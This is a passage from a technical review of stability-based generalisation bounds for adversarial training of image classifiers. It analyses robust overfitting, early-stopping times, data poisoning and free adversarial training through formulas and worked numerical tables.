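P appears next to 1/n because both are probabilities of a bad step: with probability 1/n, SGD draws the differing example, and with probability P, a shared example pushes the runs apart. The size of P matters a great deal. With η = 0.01, n = 50,000 and 78,200 steps, η√T is 2.8. The expression above is 0.03 if P is zero and 0.06 if P equals 1/n, but 0.9 if P is one in a thousand. (These figures leave out the constant factor.)

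The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and linear classifiers with a smoothed hinge loss, and it assumes Gaussian inputs. It is not a uniform stability bound, because it holds with probability tending to one over the draw of the data rather than for every pair of neighbouring training sets. Xing and colleagues use a related inequality to derive a bound on the generalisation gap from the theorem. For regression, they also assume that prediction errors do not cluster around zero when the weights are small. This assumption is reasonable for noisy data and a model with few weights, but robust overfitting occurs in networks that fit nearly all of their attacked training examples.

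The noise also adds a term of order Lξ to the optimisation error, because the algorithm follows gradients taken at slightly perturbed weights. Larger noise makes it easier to avoid the kink at the origin but limits how low the training loss can go. In the analysis, ξ therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, and ζ shrinks faster.

### From linear models to deep networks

Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression with ten weights and 1,000 examples, and measured the ratio of the change in the gradient between successive steps to the change in the weights. Noise reduced the extreme values most. With batches of 100 examples, the 99.9th percentile of the ratio fell from 323 without noise to 248 with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 234 with 0.02, while the mean fell from 179 to 168. The ratio also includes variation between batches, because each gradient came from a different batch.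 With batches of ten and noise of 0.01, the 99.9th percentile was higher, at 337.

For two-layer networks, Xing and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as for linear models. It limits the change in the loss instead of the distance between weights, which they consider uninformative when there are so many weights. The theorem assumes that gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, on Gaussian inputs with a noisy linear target, and that the network is so wide and starts from such small weights that it behaves almost like a linear model. Training is also very short, with ηT (the step size times the number of steps) set to log log n. This is about 2.4 for 50,000 examples, whereas 78,200 steps of size 0.01 give 782.

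The experiments on deep networks used CIFAR-10 and a narrow 34-layer Wide ResNet, trained for 100 epochs. Xing and colleagues treated data augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) as noise on the inputs. For the weights, they used Gaussian noise with a trainable scale in each layer. The table gives averages over five runs, with ℓ2 radius 0.5 and ℓ∞ radius 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

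| Training | Augmentation | Weight noise | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ℓ2 | No | No | 97.2% | 55.5% | 41.7 |
| Plain, ℓ2 | Yes | No | 72.5% | 52.7% | 19.8 |
| Plain, ℓ2 | Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 54.7% | 14.6 |
| Plain, ℓ∞ | No | No | 75.5% | 37.1% | 38.5 |
| Plain, ℓ∞ | Yes | No | 50.5% | 36.2% | 14.3 |
| Plain, ℓ∞ | Yes | Yes | 47.9% | 37.6% | 10.3 |
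| TRADES, ℓ2 | No | No | 91.4% | 51.6% | 39.9 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | Yes | No | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | Yes | Yes | 65.9% | 61.5% | 4.4 |

The gap shrank in every case, but with plain adversarial training this was almost entirely because the networks fitted their training images less well. Under the ℓ2 attack, augmentation and weight noise together cut the gap by 27 points, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% to 54.7%. Xing and colleagues say they aimed to reduce the gap without sacrificing test accuracy, not to raise test accuracy. When added to augmentation, weight noise raised test accuracy by 2.0 points under the ℓ2 attack and 1.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. With TRADES it added 4.5 points.

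These results are weak evidence that the improvement comes from avoiding kinks. Moving an image by several pixels changes it far more than the vanishing noise in the theorem does, and augmentation may help by making the training images more varied. The algorithm that Xing and colleagues analysed also has no trainable noise scale. They smoothed the ReLU units in the backward pass both with and without noise, so the comparison does not show how much the network's own kinks matter.

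### A bound that ignores the size of the attack

Xiao and colleagues object that the upper bound of order L(η√T + ηT/n) does not contain ε. It has the same value for ε = 16/255, where robust generalisation is very poor, as for an ε so small that adversarial training is practically ordinary training. The bound therefore cannot explain why, in experiments, the robust gap grows with a stronger attack and approaches the ordinary gap as ε goes to zero.

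The bound does not depend on the attack radius ε because the proof uses only the fact that the robust loss is convex and L-Lipschitz. Both properties hold for every ε, so the proof assumes that each kink can push the two training runs apart by up to 2ηL, whatever the radius. The non-convex proof has the same weakness because it allows the attack to change the gradient by a fixed multiple of L, however small the perturbation.

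The matching lower bound does not justify leaving ε out. It shows only that the instability occurs for some radius and some loss, and in the construction a smaller radius requires a loss with a more abrupt gradient. For a fixed loss, the jumps in the gradient can shrink as ε does. In the one-dimensional logistic example, the slope at zero jumps by exactly ε, so a shared step there can separate two nearby weights by only about ηε.

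## Bounds that grow with the perturbation size, and the stopping time they imply (2022)

A stability bound for adversarial training should shrink to the bound for ordinary training as the attack radius ε goes to zero. Xiao and colleagues obtained such a bound in 2022, in the same paper where they objected to the bound without ε. They keep the recursion of Hardt and colleagues but add, at every step, the largest change an attack of radius ε can make to the gradient. The resulting bound depends on both ε and the number of steps T, and minimising it over T gives an explicit stopping time.

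### How far an attack can change the gradient

The argument needs three conditions on the ordinary loss ℓ. It must be L-Lipschitz and β-smooth in the weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights must not change too quickly with the input:

‖∇ℓ(w; x₁, y) − ∇ℓ(w; x₂, y)‖ ≤ L_z ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The norm on the right is the one that limits the attack. Now take two weight vectors u and v, with worst inputs x₁ for u and x₂ for v. The gradients of the robust loss are the gradients of ℓ at these inputs, so going from one to the other means changing the weights and then the input:

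‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ + L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Farnia and Ozdaglar used strong concavity to show that x₁ and x₂ are close whenever u and v are. Without strong concavity, x₁ and x₂ may lie on opposite sides of the ball. But both are within ε of the original input, so they are at most 2ε apart, and

‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ + κ, with κ = 2L_zε.

A loss with this property is approximately smooth, and it is smooth in the usual sense if κ is zero. Every L-Lipschitz loss satisfies the condition with κ = 2L, because no two of its gradients can differ by more than 2L. Approximate smoothness makes a difference to stability, but Xiao and colleagues point out that optimisation research rarely uses it, since gradient descent converges no faster on an approximately smooth loss than on a general non-smooth one.

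In the one-dimensional logistic example, the loss is log(1 + exp(wx′)) with x′ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At w = 0, its gradient with respect to w is x′/2, so two attacked inputs 2ε apart give gradients that differ by ε, which equals the jump in the adversarial loss's slope there. However, the theorem requires a single L_z that holds for all weights. The weight gradient changes with x′ at a rate of up to about 1.1 across all weights, so κ is about 2.2ε, roughly twice the actual jump.

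With more than one input coordinate, L_z can be far larger. For logistic regression it is at least ‖w‖‖x‖/4 at any input with score zero, so it is finite only if the weights are bounded. If both norms are 10, L_z is at least 25. The bound of Hardt and colleagues did not contain the norms of the weights, but they reappear here through L_z. L_z also depends on how distance between inputs is measured. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a gradient that changes at rate 1 in Euclidean distance may change at a rate of up to √3072, or about 55, in ℓ∞ distance.

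ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness conditions. Xiao and colleagues defend assuming smoothness by citing results that the loss of a very wide network is nearly smooth.

### The convex bound

Suppose the robust loss is also convex in the weights. Two runs on neighbouring training sets take a step on an example that both sets share, with gradients g and g′ at weights u and v. For a smooth loss, the inner product ⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ was at least ‖g − g′‖²/β, which stopped the runs from moving apart. Xiao and colleagues prove a weaker version for approximately smooth losses. Whenever the gradients differ by more than κ,

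⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ ≥ (‖g − g′‖ − κ)²/β.

The proof starts from the fact that, at distance r from any point, the loss lies above its tangent at that point by at most κr + βr²/2. So if the gradient at a point has length G > κ, some downhill step lowers the loss by at least (G − κ)²/(2β). Applying this bound to the loss minus its tangent at u and to the loss minus its tangent at v, then adding the two results, gives the inequality.

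It follows that a shared step of size η ≤ 1/β increases the distance between the runs by at most ηκ. If the gradients differ by κ or less, this is immediate. If they differ by more, substituting the inequality into the formula for the squared distance after a step shows that the new distance is at most δ + ηκ, where δ is the old one. A step on the example that differs adds at most 2ηL, as before, and happens with probability 1/n. Hence

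E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + (κ + 2L/n)η,

and after T steps the generalisation gap is at most

L(κ + 2L/n)ηT = 2L(L_zε + L/n)ηT.

With ε = 0, this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues, but the attack term soon dominates as ε grows. For L = L_z = 1 and 50,000 examples, the two terms in the bracket are equal when ε is 0.00002, or about 0.005 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the attack term is 1,500 times the other, so adding data barely reduces the bound.

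### Does the gap have to grow linearly?

Xiao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the weights can be as large as order

κη√T + LηT/n.

The proof uses the construction of Bassily and colleagues, with the kinked part of the loss scaled down so that its gradients have length κ. The kinks are built directly into h rather than produced by an attack on a smooth loss. The proof also analyses full-batch gradient descent, although the theorem is about SGD, whose √T term is smaller during the first pass.

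The lower bound depends on κ in the same way as the upper bound, but it grows with √T instead of T. This gap is large enough that the older bound of Bassily and colleagues, which ignores ε, soon becomes tighter than the upper bound of Xiao and colleagues. The older bound limits the distance to 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n, which is smaller once T exceeds about (2L/κ)². For L = 1 and κ = 0.06, that is 1,110 steps, or less than three epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

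The inner-product inequality in fact yields a stronger result than the one that Xiao and colleagues draw from it. Write Δ for ‖g − g′‖. For η ≤ 1/β, a shared step changes the squared distance by at most

η²Δ² − 2η²(Δ − κ)²

when Δ > κ, and by at most η²κ² otherwise. The expression is largest at Δ = 2κ, where it equals 2κ²η². The squared distance therefore grows by at most 2κ²η² per shared step, and the lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. With the steps on the differing example included, the expected distance is at most

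√2·κη√T + 2LηT/n.

This matches the lower bound in both κ and T up to a constant factor, so for convex losses the attack term grows as √T rather than T. The next table compares the resulting bounds on the gap for L = L_z = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, with all constants included.

| Epochs | Steps T | Linear bound, ε = 0.03 | Bound that ignores ε | Square-root bound, ε = 0.03 | Smooth bound, ε = 0 |
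|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 3,910 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.055 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | 19,550 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.0078 |
| 200 | 78,200 | 47 | 5.7 | 0.27 | 0.031 |

After 200 epochs, the linear bound is about 175 times the square-root bound, although both follow from the same assumptions.

### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

If the robust loss is λ-strongly convex, a shared step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ before adding ηκ. Older separations then fade, and the gap is at most

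Lκ/λ + 2L²/(λn)

for any number of steps. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear for such a loss, but that adversarial training would still do worse than ordinary training by an amount of order κ. The bound is small only for a large λ. With λ = 0.0005, the weight decay in their experiments, and κ = 0.06, the first term alone is 120.

The κ term comes from how SGD moves near a kink, not from the training problem itself. In their 2024 paper on stable algorithms, Xiao and colleagues show that the exact minimiser of a λ-strongly convex training loss moves by at most 2L/(λn) when one example changes, whether or not the loss is smooth. An algorithm that gets close enough to the minimiser therefore avoids the κ term.

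For a non-convex loss, a shared step can multiply the distance by 1 + ηβ as well as add ηκ. Xiao and colleagues take step sizes of at most c/t and follow Hardt and colleagues in allowing for the t₀ steps before training meets the differing example. With a = βc and losses between 0 and B, the appendix to the 2022 paper gives

gap ≤ Bt₀/(n − 1) + ((2L² + Lκn)/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^a.

The theorem in the main text sets t₀ = 1 and c = 1/β, so a = 1 and the printed bound grows linearly with T. Their 2024 paper summarises the same result as T^q·ε + T^q/n with q between 0 and 1, which is consistent with the theorem because it corresponds to smaller steps, with c below 1/β.

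Setting t₀ = 1 is very wasteful when a larger value is possible. If the best t₀ is no larger than n, the appendix gives

gap ≤ (2/(n − 1)) · B^(a/(a+1)) · ((2L² + Lκn)/β)^(1/(a+1)) · T^(a/(a+1)).

With B = L = β = c = 1, κ = 0.06, 50,000 examples and 78,200 steps, the appendix formula gives a bound of 0.61. The theorem in the main text gives about 4,700, although the loss cannot exceed 1. For ordinary training, the appendix formula gives 0.016, the same as the bound of Hardt and colleagues, so the attack greatly increases even the better bound. This bound now depends on the square root of ε, so doubling ε raises it by a factor of about 1.4. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness (resistance to most perturbations in the set rather than to all of them), reuses this kind of argument in its stability analysis.

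The optimisation side is less satisfactory for non-convex losses. Xiao and colleagues prove that at some step the squared length of the gradient is, on average, at most

κ²/τ² + 2κσ/τ + a term of order 1/√T,

where σ² is the variance of the stochastic gradients and τ is a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms remain however long training runs, so the result does not guarantee convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. Adding this to the generalisation bound, they describe the total error as order κT + T/n + 1/√T plus a constant, and conclude that the non-convex case is much like the convex one. But the sum mixes a bound on the gradient with a bound on the loss. They acknowledge that a further condition, under which small gradients imply a nearly minimal loss, is needed to turn one into the other. The two parts also use different step sizes, c/t for the gap and a constant 1/√T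 for the optimisation. No stopping time for neural networks follows from it.

### The stopping time

For convex losses, there is a standard bound on the optimisation error. With D for the distance from the initial weights to the optimal ones, some step among the first T has an error of at most D²/(ηT) + L²η. Adding the linear bound on the gap gives

excess risk ≤ LκηT + 2L²ηT/n + D²/(ηT) + L²η.

Longer training makes the first two terms larger and the third smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the stopping time

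T* = D / (η√(Lκ + 2L²/n)),

at which the bound equals

2D√(Lκ + 2L²/n) + L²η.

Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. In adversarial training the term LκηT eventually dominates and the total rises from then on, whereas in ordinary training κ is zero and training too long does little harm.

For illustration, let L = L_z = 1, D = 10, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000. At ε = 0 the formula gives 158,000 steps, or 404 epochs, with a bound of 0.14. At ε = 0.03 it gives 4,080 steps, or ten epochs, with a bound of 4.9. This is more than twice the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, under any attack. With these constants, the bound at the recommended stopping time falls below 2.3 only for radii under about 1.7/255.

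The stopping time also depends heavily on how tightly one bounds the gap. If the square-root bound replaces the linear one, the same constants give:

| Attack radius and gap bound | Stopping time (steps) | Epochs | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 158,000 | 404 | 0.14 |
| ε = 0.03, linear | 4,080 | 10 | 4.9 |
| ε = 0.03, square root | 70,800 | 181 | 0.41 |

The network and data are the same in the last two rows. The recommended stopping time is earlier under attack in both, but it is ten epochs in one and 181 in the other.

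Even with the right proof, the constants would be unknown. D is the distance to weights that training has not yet found, and nobody knows L or L_z for a deep network. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that T* is unknown in practice and suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

The formula for T* can be tested without knowing the constants. When the attack term dominates, T* is proportional to 1/√ε, so robust test accuracy should take about 2.2 times as long to peak at a radius of 2/255 as at 10/255 if the other constants stay the same. T* is also inversely proportional to the step size, so lowering the learning rate should delay the peak. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in test error that Rice and colleagues saw soon after the learning rate dropped.

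### Cyclic learning rates and averaged weights

Xiao and colleagues apply the convex bound to two common training techniques. In a cyclic schedule, the learning rate rises linearly from zero to a peak and falls linearly back to zero. If the peak is 2η, the average is η, so the step sizes over T steps add up to ηT and the gap bound is the same as for a fixed step size η. The schedule therefore lowers the bound only if it uses fewer steps, and halving the number of steps halves the bound. For this reason, they describe the cyclic schedule as another form of early stopping.

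They do not prove that fewer steps are enough, and they remark that optimisation theory does not clearly explain why such schedules are fast. The bound on the optimisation error gets slightly worse, with its last term rising from L²η to (4/3)L²η, because large steps count for more in the sum of squares. The peak step size, 2η, must also satisfy the condition on step sizes, so it can be at most 1/β.

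For stochastic weight averaging, the theorem concerns the plain average of all the weights from the first step to the last. As in the analysis of ordinary training by Hardt and colleagues, averaging halves the bound on the gap, to

L(κ/2 + L/n)ηT.

The bound on the optimisation error does not change. In the example with ε = 0.03, averaging moves the stopping time from 4,080 to about 5,770 steps and lowers the bound on the excess risk from 4.9 to 3.5.

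The theorem shows no special advantage for adversarial training, since ordinary training benefits equally. The averages that people use also lower the bound very little. An exponential moving average with τ = 0.999 lags behind the current weights by about 1,000 steps, which lowers the linear bound by only 1.3% after 78,200 steps. The theorem therefore probably doesn't explain most of the robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues gained from a moving average.

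### Experiments with different radii

Xiao and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs against ℓ∞ PGD attacks. They saw the same robust overfitting with the learning-rate schedule of Rice and colleagues, and again when they trained an existing robust ImageNet network for 50 more epochs.

The more informative runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01, as the stopping-time formula assumes. The radii were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, evidently in units of 1/255. On all three smaller datasets, robust test accuracy declined faster at larger radii. Late in training, the gap between training and test accuracy was also larger than the remaining training error, as one would expect if the term LκηT dominated. Other runs used a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rose for 80 epochs and fell for 120. These runs were as long as the others, so they did not test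 whether the benefit comes from a shorter run.

Xiao and colleagues also compare the shapes of the curves. They describe the decline as nearly proportional to T at radius 2 and closer to √T at the large radii, which they say matches their upper and lower bounds. This reading is doubtful. They report no error bars or fitted curves, and they name the change in shape as an open question. The bounds concern the loss, which can keep growing, whereas accuracy has to level off and may do so sooner when it falls faster. For convex losses, the square-root bound also rules out a gap that keeps growing like εT, so a linear decline at radius 2 would have to come from non-convexity or from something other than the attack term.

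Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, tested the convex theory on a convex problem. In diffusion training, several learners, each with its own data, take gradient steps separately and then average their weights with those of their neighbours. For K learners with N examples each, Hosseini and colleagues prove the convex bound of Xiao and colleagues with KN in place of n, and they too recommend early stopping.

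Their test used logistic regression with ten learners, ten examples per learner and 200 input coordinates. The examples came from two Gaussian distributions, with 10% of the labels flipped. Averaged over 15 trials, the robust generalisation gap grew with both ε and T for all four patterns of connection tested between the learners. The gap was smaller when all the learners were connected than when they worked alone. The bound does not capture this difference because it is the same for every pattern.

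The trend agrees with the theorem, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. The robust logistic loss under a Euclidean attack has its only kink at zero weights, and training soon moves away from that point. A larger ε also increases the Lipschitz constant of the robust loss, which would widen the gap even without kinks. The step size of 0.03 is also larger than the theorem permits. The inputs have a squared length of about 400, so the smoothness constant of the logistic loss is about 100 and the largest permitted step is about 0.01.

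### Whether a rising bound explains falling accuracy

An upper bound can rise with T while the gap stays constant or even shrinks. In the convex case, the linear bound rises even where the gap provably vanishes. Xiao and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that the bound suggests robust test error increases with T even with infinitely many training examples, but that inference fails for a fixed number of steps.

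After T steps on single examples, the weights depend on at most T of the n training examples. The unused examples are equivalent to test examples, so they contribute nothing to the expected gap. If the loss lies between 0 and B, this gap is at most BT/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The linear bound goes to LκηT instead, because its recursion adds ηκ at every shared step. This includes the steps before the differing example is used, when the two runs have identical weights and gradients and so cannot separate.

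With several passes over the data, T is larger than n and the bound BT/n is useless, so this argument doesn't cover training that reuses examples. It is consistent with the experiments on generated images, in which robust overfitting disappeared when most of each batch was new.

The lower bound does not close the gap in the argument, because it shows only that two weight vectors can end up far apart for one specially built loss when training starts from zero. It does not show that this happens with an image classifier, or that a classifier's robust loss differs much between two such weight vectors.

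The test loss is the training loss plus the generalisation gap, so it can fall while the gap grows, as long as the training loss falls faster. A large gap can also occur alongside a good test loss. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) constructs convex problems on which SGD reaches the best possible rate for the population loss but does not minimise the training loss, so the two differ by a constant amount. This gap comes from underfitting, the opposite of robust overfitting, but a stability bound has to cover both because it limits the size of the gap in either direction.

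Measuring the quantities in the proof would give more direct evidence. One could train the paired networks of Hardt and colleagues adversarially at several radii and check whether the distance between their weights grows with ε. One could also change L_z while holding ε and the data fixed. Xiao and colleagues suggest improving adversarial training with smoother activation functions such as SiLU, or with a penalty on L_z near the current weights. If κ drives robust overfitting, either change should delay the decline in robust test accuracy.

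## How the data, the attack and the order of updates change the bounds (2021–2025)

The bound with attack term LκηT takes the worst case over all datasets and covers training that computes a complete attack before each weight update. Later work changes both conditions, and several papers also study attacks that miss the worst input. Averaging over datasets barely changes the attack term. Smoother or more gradual attacks can remove it, but only under assumptions that fit trained networks poorly.

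### Averaging over datasets

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, replace uniform stability with on-average stability. Let S be a random training set, z a fresh example, and Sᵢ the set S with z in place of its i-th example. An algorithm has on-average stability γ if, for every position i,

E[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(Sᵢ); z) ] ≤ γ,

where the expectation covers the data as well as the randomness in training. Uniform stability demands the same inequality for the worst pair of datasets and the worst test example.

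The weaker condition is enough because the expected generalisation gap is the average of these n expectations. If training visits the examples in random order, every position is equivalent, so the smallest valid γ equals the expected gap. Any slack in the final bound therefore comes from later steps in the proof, not from the definition.

For example, if an algorithm returns the mean of n numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number can change the result by as much as 1/n. But if the numbers follow a bell curve around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, replacing one with another random draw changes the result by only about 0.11/n on average.

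### Convex losses

In the usual convex proof, a step on the differing example pushes the two runs apart by at most 2ηL, since no gradient is longer than L. Wang and colleagues use the average gradient length instead. They split each gradient into the gradient of the population robust loss and a deviation from it, whose mean squared length is at most σ². The population gradients cannot stay long for many steps, because each one lowers the population loss, which can fall by at most r, the difference between its initial value and its minimum. For a constant step size this gives

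gap ≤ L(κ + 2σ/n)ηT + (4L/n)·√(ηT)·√(r + βσ²η²T/2 + κLηT).

The older bound is L(κ + 2L/n)ηT. The new bound is tighter when examples have similar gradients (small σ) and training starts near a good solution (small r). If σ and ε are negligible, the new bound reduces to 4L√(rηT)/n, which grows as √T. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of initial weights matters for robust generalisation.

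They also say their bounds are never worse than the uniform ones. For the convex formula, this is true only if one takes the smaller of the two bounds, because the new one is larger when σ is close to L.

Under attack the improvement is tiny. Take one pass over 50,000 examples with L = L_z = β = 1, η = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and r = 1:

| Attack radius | Uniform bound | Data-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
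| ε = 0 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| ε = 0.03 | 30.02 | 30.01 |

The term LκηT makes up almost all of the second row, and κ still contains the global constant L_z. The square-root argument for convex losses also applies here because it involves only shared examples. It reduces the 30 to 0.19, which is still many times the data-dependent part.

The theorem also covers only the first pass through the training data, because its proof requires every example to be new. It therefore does not cover the stage at which robust overfitting typically begins on CIFAR-10, after about a hundred passes.

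### Non-convex losses and the starting point

For non-convex losses, with step sizes c/t, Wang and colleagues replace two more global constants. The final robust test loss R_end takes the place of the largest possible loss. The smoothness constant β gives way to β₀, which is the smaller of β and an estimate of the curvature near the initial weights. That estimate contains the average size of the loss's second derivatives at the start, plus terms that grow with ε, σ and r. The bound is

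gap ≤ ((1 + 1/(cβ₀))/n) · (2cL² + ncLκ)^(1/(1+cβ₀)) · (R_end·T)^(cβ₀/(1+cβ₀)).

The step size must meet severe conditions, one of which is c ≤ 1/(8β²(ln T)²). For β = 1 and 50,000 steps, c can be at most 0.0011, so the step sizes over the whole pass add up to at most 0.012. With L = 1, two runs can then end at most 0.024 apart, because each moves at most 0.012, and the gap is therefore at most 0.024. For κ = 0.06, R_end = 1 and β₀ = 1, the formula gives 0.06, which is worse than this trivial bound.

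With these constants, reducing the initial curvature β₀ from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound from 0.06 to 0.60, because of the factor 1/(cβ₀). Wang and colleagues say that a smaller β₀ tightens the bound, as lower curvature should. The recursion behind the formula does improve as β₀ falls, but the proof then drops a negative term that matters when cβ₀ is small. The proof also integrates the second derivative of the robust loss along the line between the two runs, which is not valid if that line crosses a kink.

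A version of the bound for several passes over the data uses β again, and its only data-dependent quantity is R_end. This adds little, because the loss is non-negative, so the gap cannot exceed the test loss anyway.

### Poisoned data

A bound that depends on the data distribution can change with the data. Wang and colleagues apply their bound to data poisoning, in which an attacker slightly alters training images so that networks trained on them perform badly on clean images. Some poisons work even against adversarial training. One explanation is that they add features that are easy to learn but absent from clean images.

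In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with an attack radius of 4/255. The poison could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They poisoned the test images in the same way, so that both sets came from the same altered distribution. Effective poisons, such as error-minimising noise, narrowed the robust generalisation gap. On CIFAR-100, strengthening one of the poisons narrowed the gap further and lowered robust test accuracy.

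This matches the direction the theory predicts. If the planted features make the poisoned data easy to fit, r, R_end and the bound all fall. A uniform stability bound would be the same for any data with the same constants. But the main experiments measure gaps and accuracies, not σ, r or the curvature, so they don't show which of these quantities is responsible.

### When the attack misses the worst input

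PGD only approximates the worst input. Xing and colleagues allow for this in their convex analysis by assuming that the computed attack always lands within a distance Δ of an exact one. The distance between two runs on neighbouring datasets is then at most of order

L(η√T + ηT/n) + L_zΔηT.

The new term grows linearly in T rather than as √T. The √T rate came from the convexity of the robust loss, but a gradient computed at an inexact attack may not be a gradient of the robust loss, and the errors can add up in the same direction at every step. With L = L_z = 1, η = 0.01 and T = 78,200, the new term exceeds Lη√T once Δ is above 0.0036, about an eighth of a radius of 0.03.

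Xiao and colleagues add the same kind of error to their own bound, which becomes

gap ≤ 2L( L_z(ε + Δ) + L/n )ηT.

The exact and the computed attack both lie in the same ball, so Δ is at most 2ε and the attack term can at most triple. Xiao and colleagues interpret this to mean that training with weak attacks generalises worse, which they say also happens in practice. They acknowledge that the order of the bound is the same for every attack, and suggest that their smoothness assumption or uniform stability itself may be too weak to reveal differences between attacks.

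Their assumptions give the bound without Δ. Suppose two runs, at weights u and v, attack a shared example by any method and produce inputs x₁ and x₂. If both runs used x₁, the step could not move them apart, because the ordinary loss is convex and smooth. Using x₂ in the second run changes its gradient by at most L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖, which is at most 2L_zε = κ. The distance between u and v therefore grows by at most ηκ, as for a perfect attack. With no attack, x₁ = x₂ and this term is zero, even though Δ can then be as large as ε.

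In this theory, the bound on the gap depends on how far apart the two runs' attacked inputs are. A weak attack can keep them very close, so the theory does not predict that weaker attacks widen the gap. But a weak attack may also leave the robust loss high on both training and test images, in which case the small gap is not useful.

In simulations by Xing and colleagues, errors in the attack widened the generalisation gap in every setting, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments multi-step PGD gave better results than a single-step attack. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is hard to attribute to stability, because a multi-step attack also trains the network on a loss closer to the one used in evaluation.

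### Attacks that respond abruptly to the weights

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, base their analysis on the expansiveness q of an attack. They define q as the largest value of ‖x₁ − x₂‖/‖u − v‖, where x₁ and x₂ are the attacked versions of the same input at weights u and v. They exclude pairs of weights closer than a small threshold, because a single jump in the attacked input would otherwise make q infinite. The strong concavity that Farnia and Ozdaglar assumed guarantees that the exact attack has q ≤ β/λ.

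PGD has poor expansiveness because of the sign function. If a pixel's gradient is 0.0001 in one run and −0.0001 in the other, the attack moves the pixel a full step in opposite directions. Tian and Mao replace sign(g) with tanh(kg), which changes gradually. With k = 100, these gradients move the pixel only 1% of a step in each direction.

For non-convex losses and step sizes up to 1/β, they bound the expected distance between the runs by

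(2L/(βn)) · Σ (2 + qL_z/β)^t, summed over t from 0 to T.

For a fixed number of steps, this bound shrinks as 1/n, unlike every bound with a separate κ term. Tian and Mao criticise the bounds of Xiao and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues for not shrinking in this way. However, their own bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. With L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, it exceeds 1 after 14 steps, even if q is zero. For convex losses, the 2 in the bracket becomes 1, so when q = 0 the bound grows only linearly.

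The bound also depends on the attack used to measure robustness, which can differ from the one used in training. If the evaluation uses sign-based PGD, the bound on the gap tends to a constant instead of zero as n grows, because a tiny difference in weights could move the attacked image by up to 2ε√d in Euclidean distance, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this distance is about 3.5.

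Tian and Mao's experiments compare smooth attacks with abrupt ones. Lowering k reduced the generalisation gap, as the theory predicts. But the sign-based attack was also stronger, and training with the smoother attacks could leave a network vulnerable to it even on the training images. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because these networks learned less robustness. Robust overfitting also does not require a strong attack. In another run, Tian and Mao trained on CIFAR-10 with only three PGD steps of 7/255, and the test error under that same attack began to rise after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

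### Free adversarial training

A gradual attack can also come from spreading its steps over several weight updates. Free adversarial training, introduced in 2019 to save computation, does this by reusing each gradient computation. For each batch it chooses random starting perturbations and then repeats the following s times:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed images, which gives the gradients with respect to both the weights and the images.
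2. Update the weights with the first gradient.
3. Move the perturbations one step along the second gradient and project them back into the permitted set.

Free training then moves on to the next batch. It needs one forward and one backward pass for each weight update, whereas ten-step PGD training needs eleven of each.

Farnia and Ozdaglar had already found that updating both sides of a min-max problem at similar rates could improve generalisation when the problem is neither convex nor concave, though it made little difference to their bounds in the convex-concave case. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) apply this idea to classifiers in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*. They assume a smooth ordinary loss between 0 and 1, ℓ2 attacks and step sizes that fall as c/t. They do not assume that the loss is convex in the weights or concave in the input.

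For PGD training with an exact attack, their bound is of order (T/n)^q, where q = a/(a + 1) and a = βc. Once T is proportional to n, it no longer shrinks with more data. For free training the order is T^q/n, with a larger a:

a_free = βc · (1 + βc/s + αεβ/g)^(s−1).

Here each attack step has length αε, and g is the smallest length of the loss gradient with respect to the image during training.

The improvement comes from how the perturbations evolve. Two runs with the same weights, batch and random start produce the same perturbations. If their weights differ slightly, their attack steps also differ only slightly, provided the image gradient is not close to zero, where a small change in weights could change its direction sharply. A shared batch therefore multiplies any existing distance between the two runs but never adds a fixed amount to it, so the term with κ disappears.

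How useful this is depends on the value of g. Let L = β = c = 1 (L also bounds how fast the loss changes with the image), ε = 0.03 and n = 50,000, with 78,200 updates on single examples. For free training, let s = 4 and α = 1.

| Training | Smallest image gradient g | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, exact attack | not needed | 0.61 |
| Free | 1 | 0.04 |
| Free | 0.001 | 0.39 |

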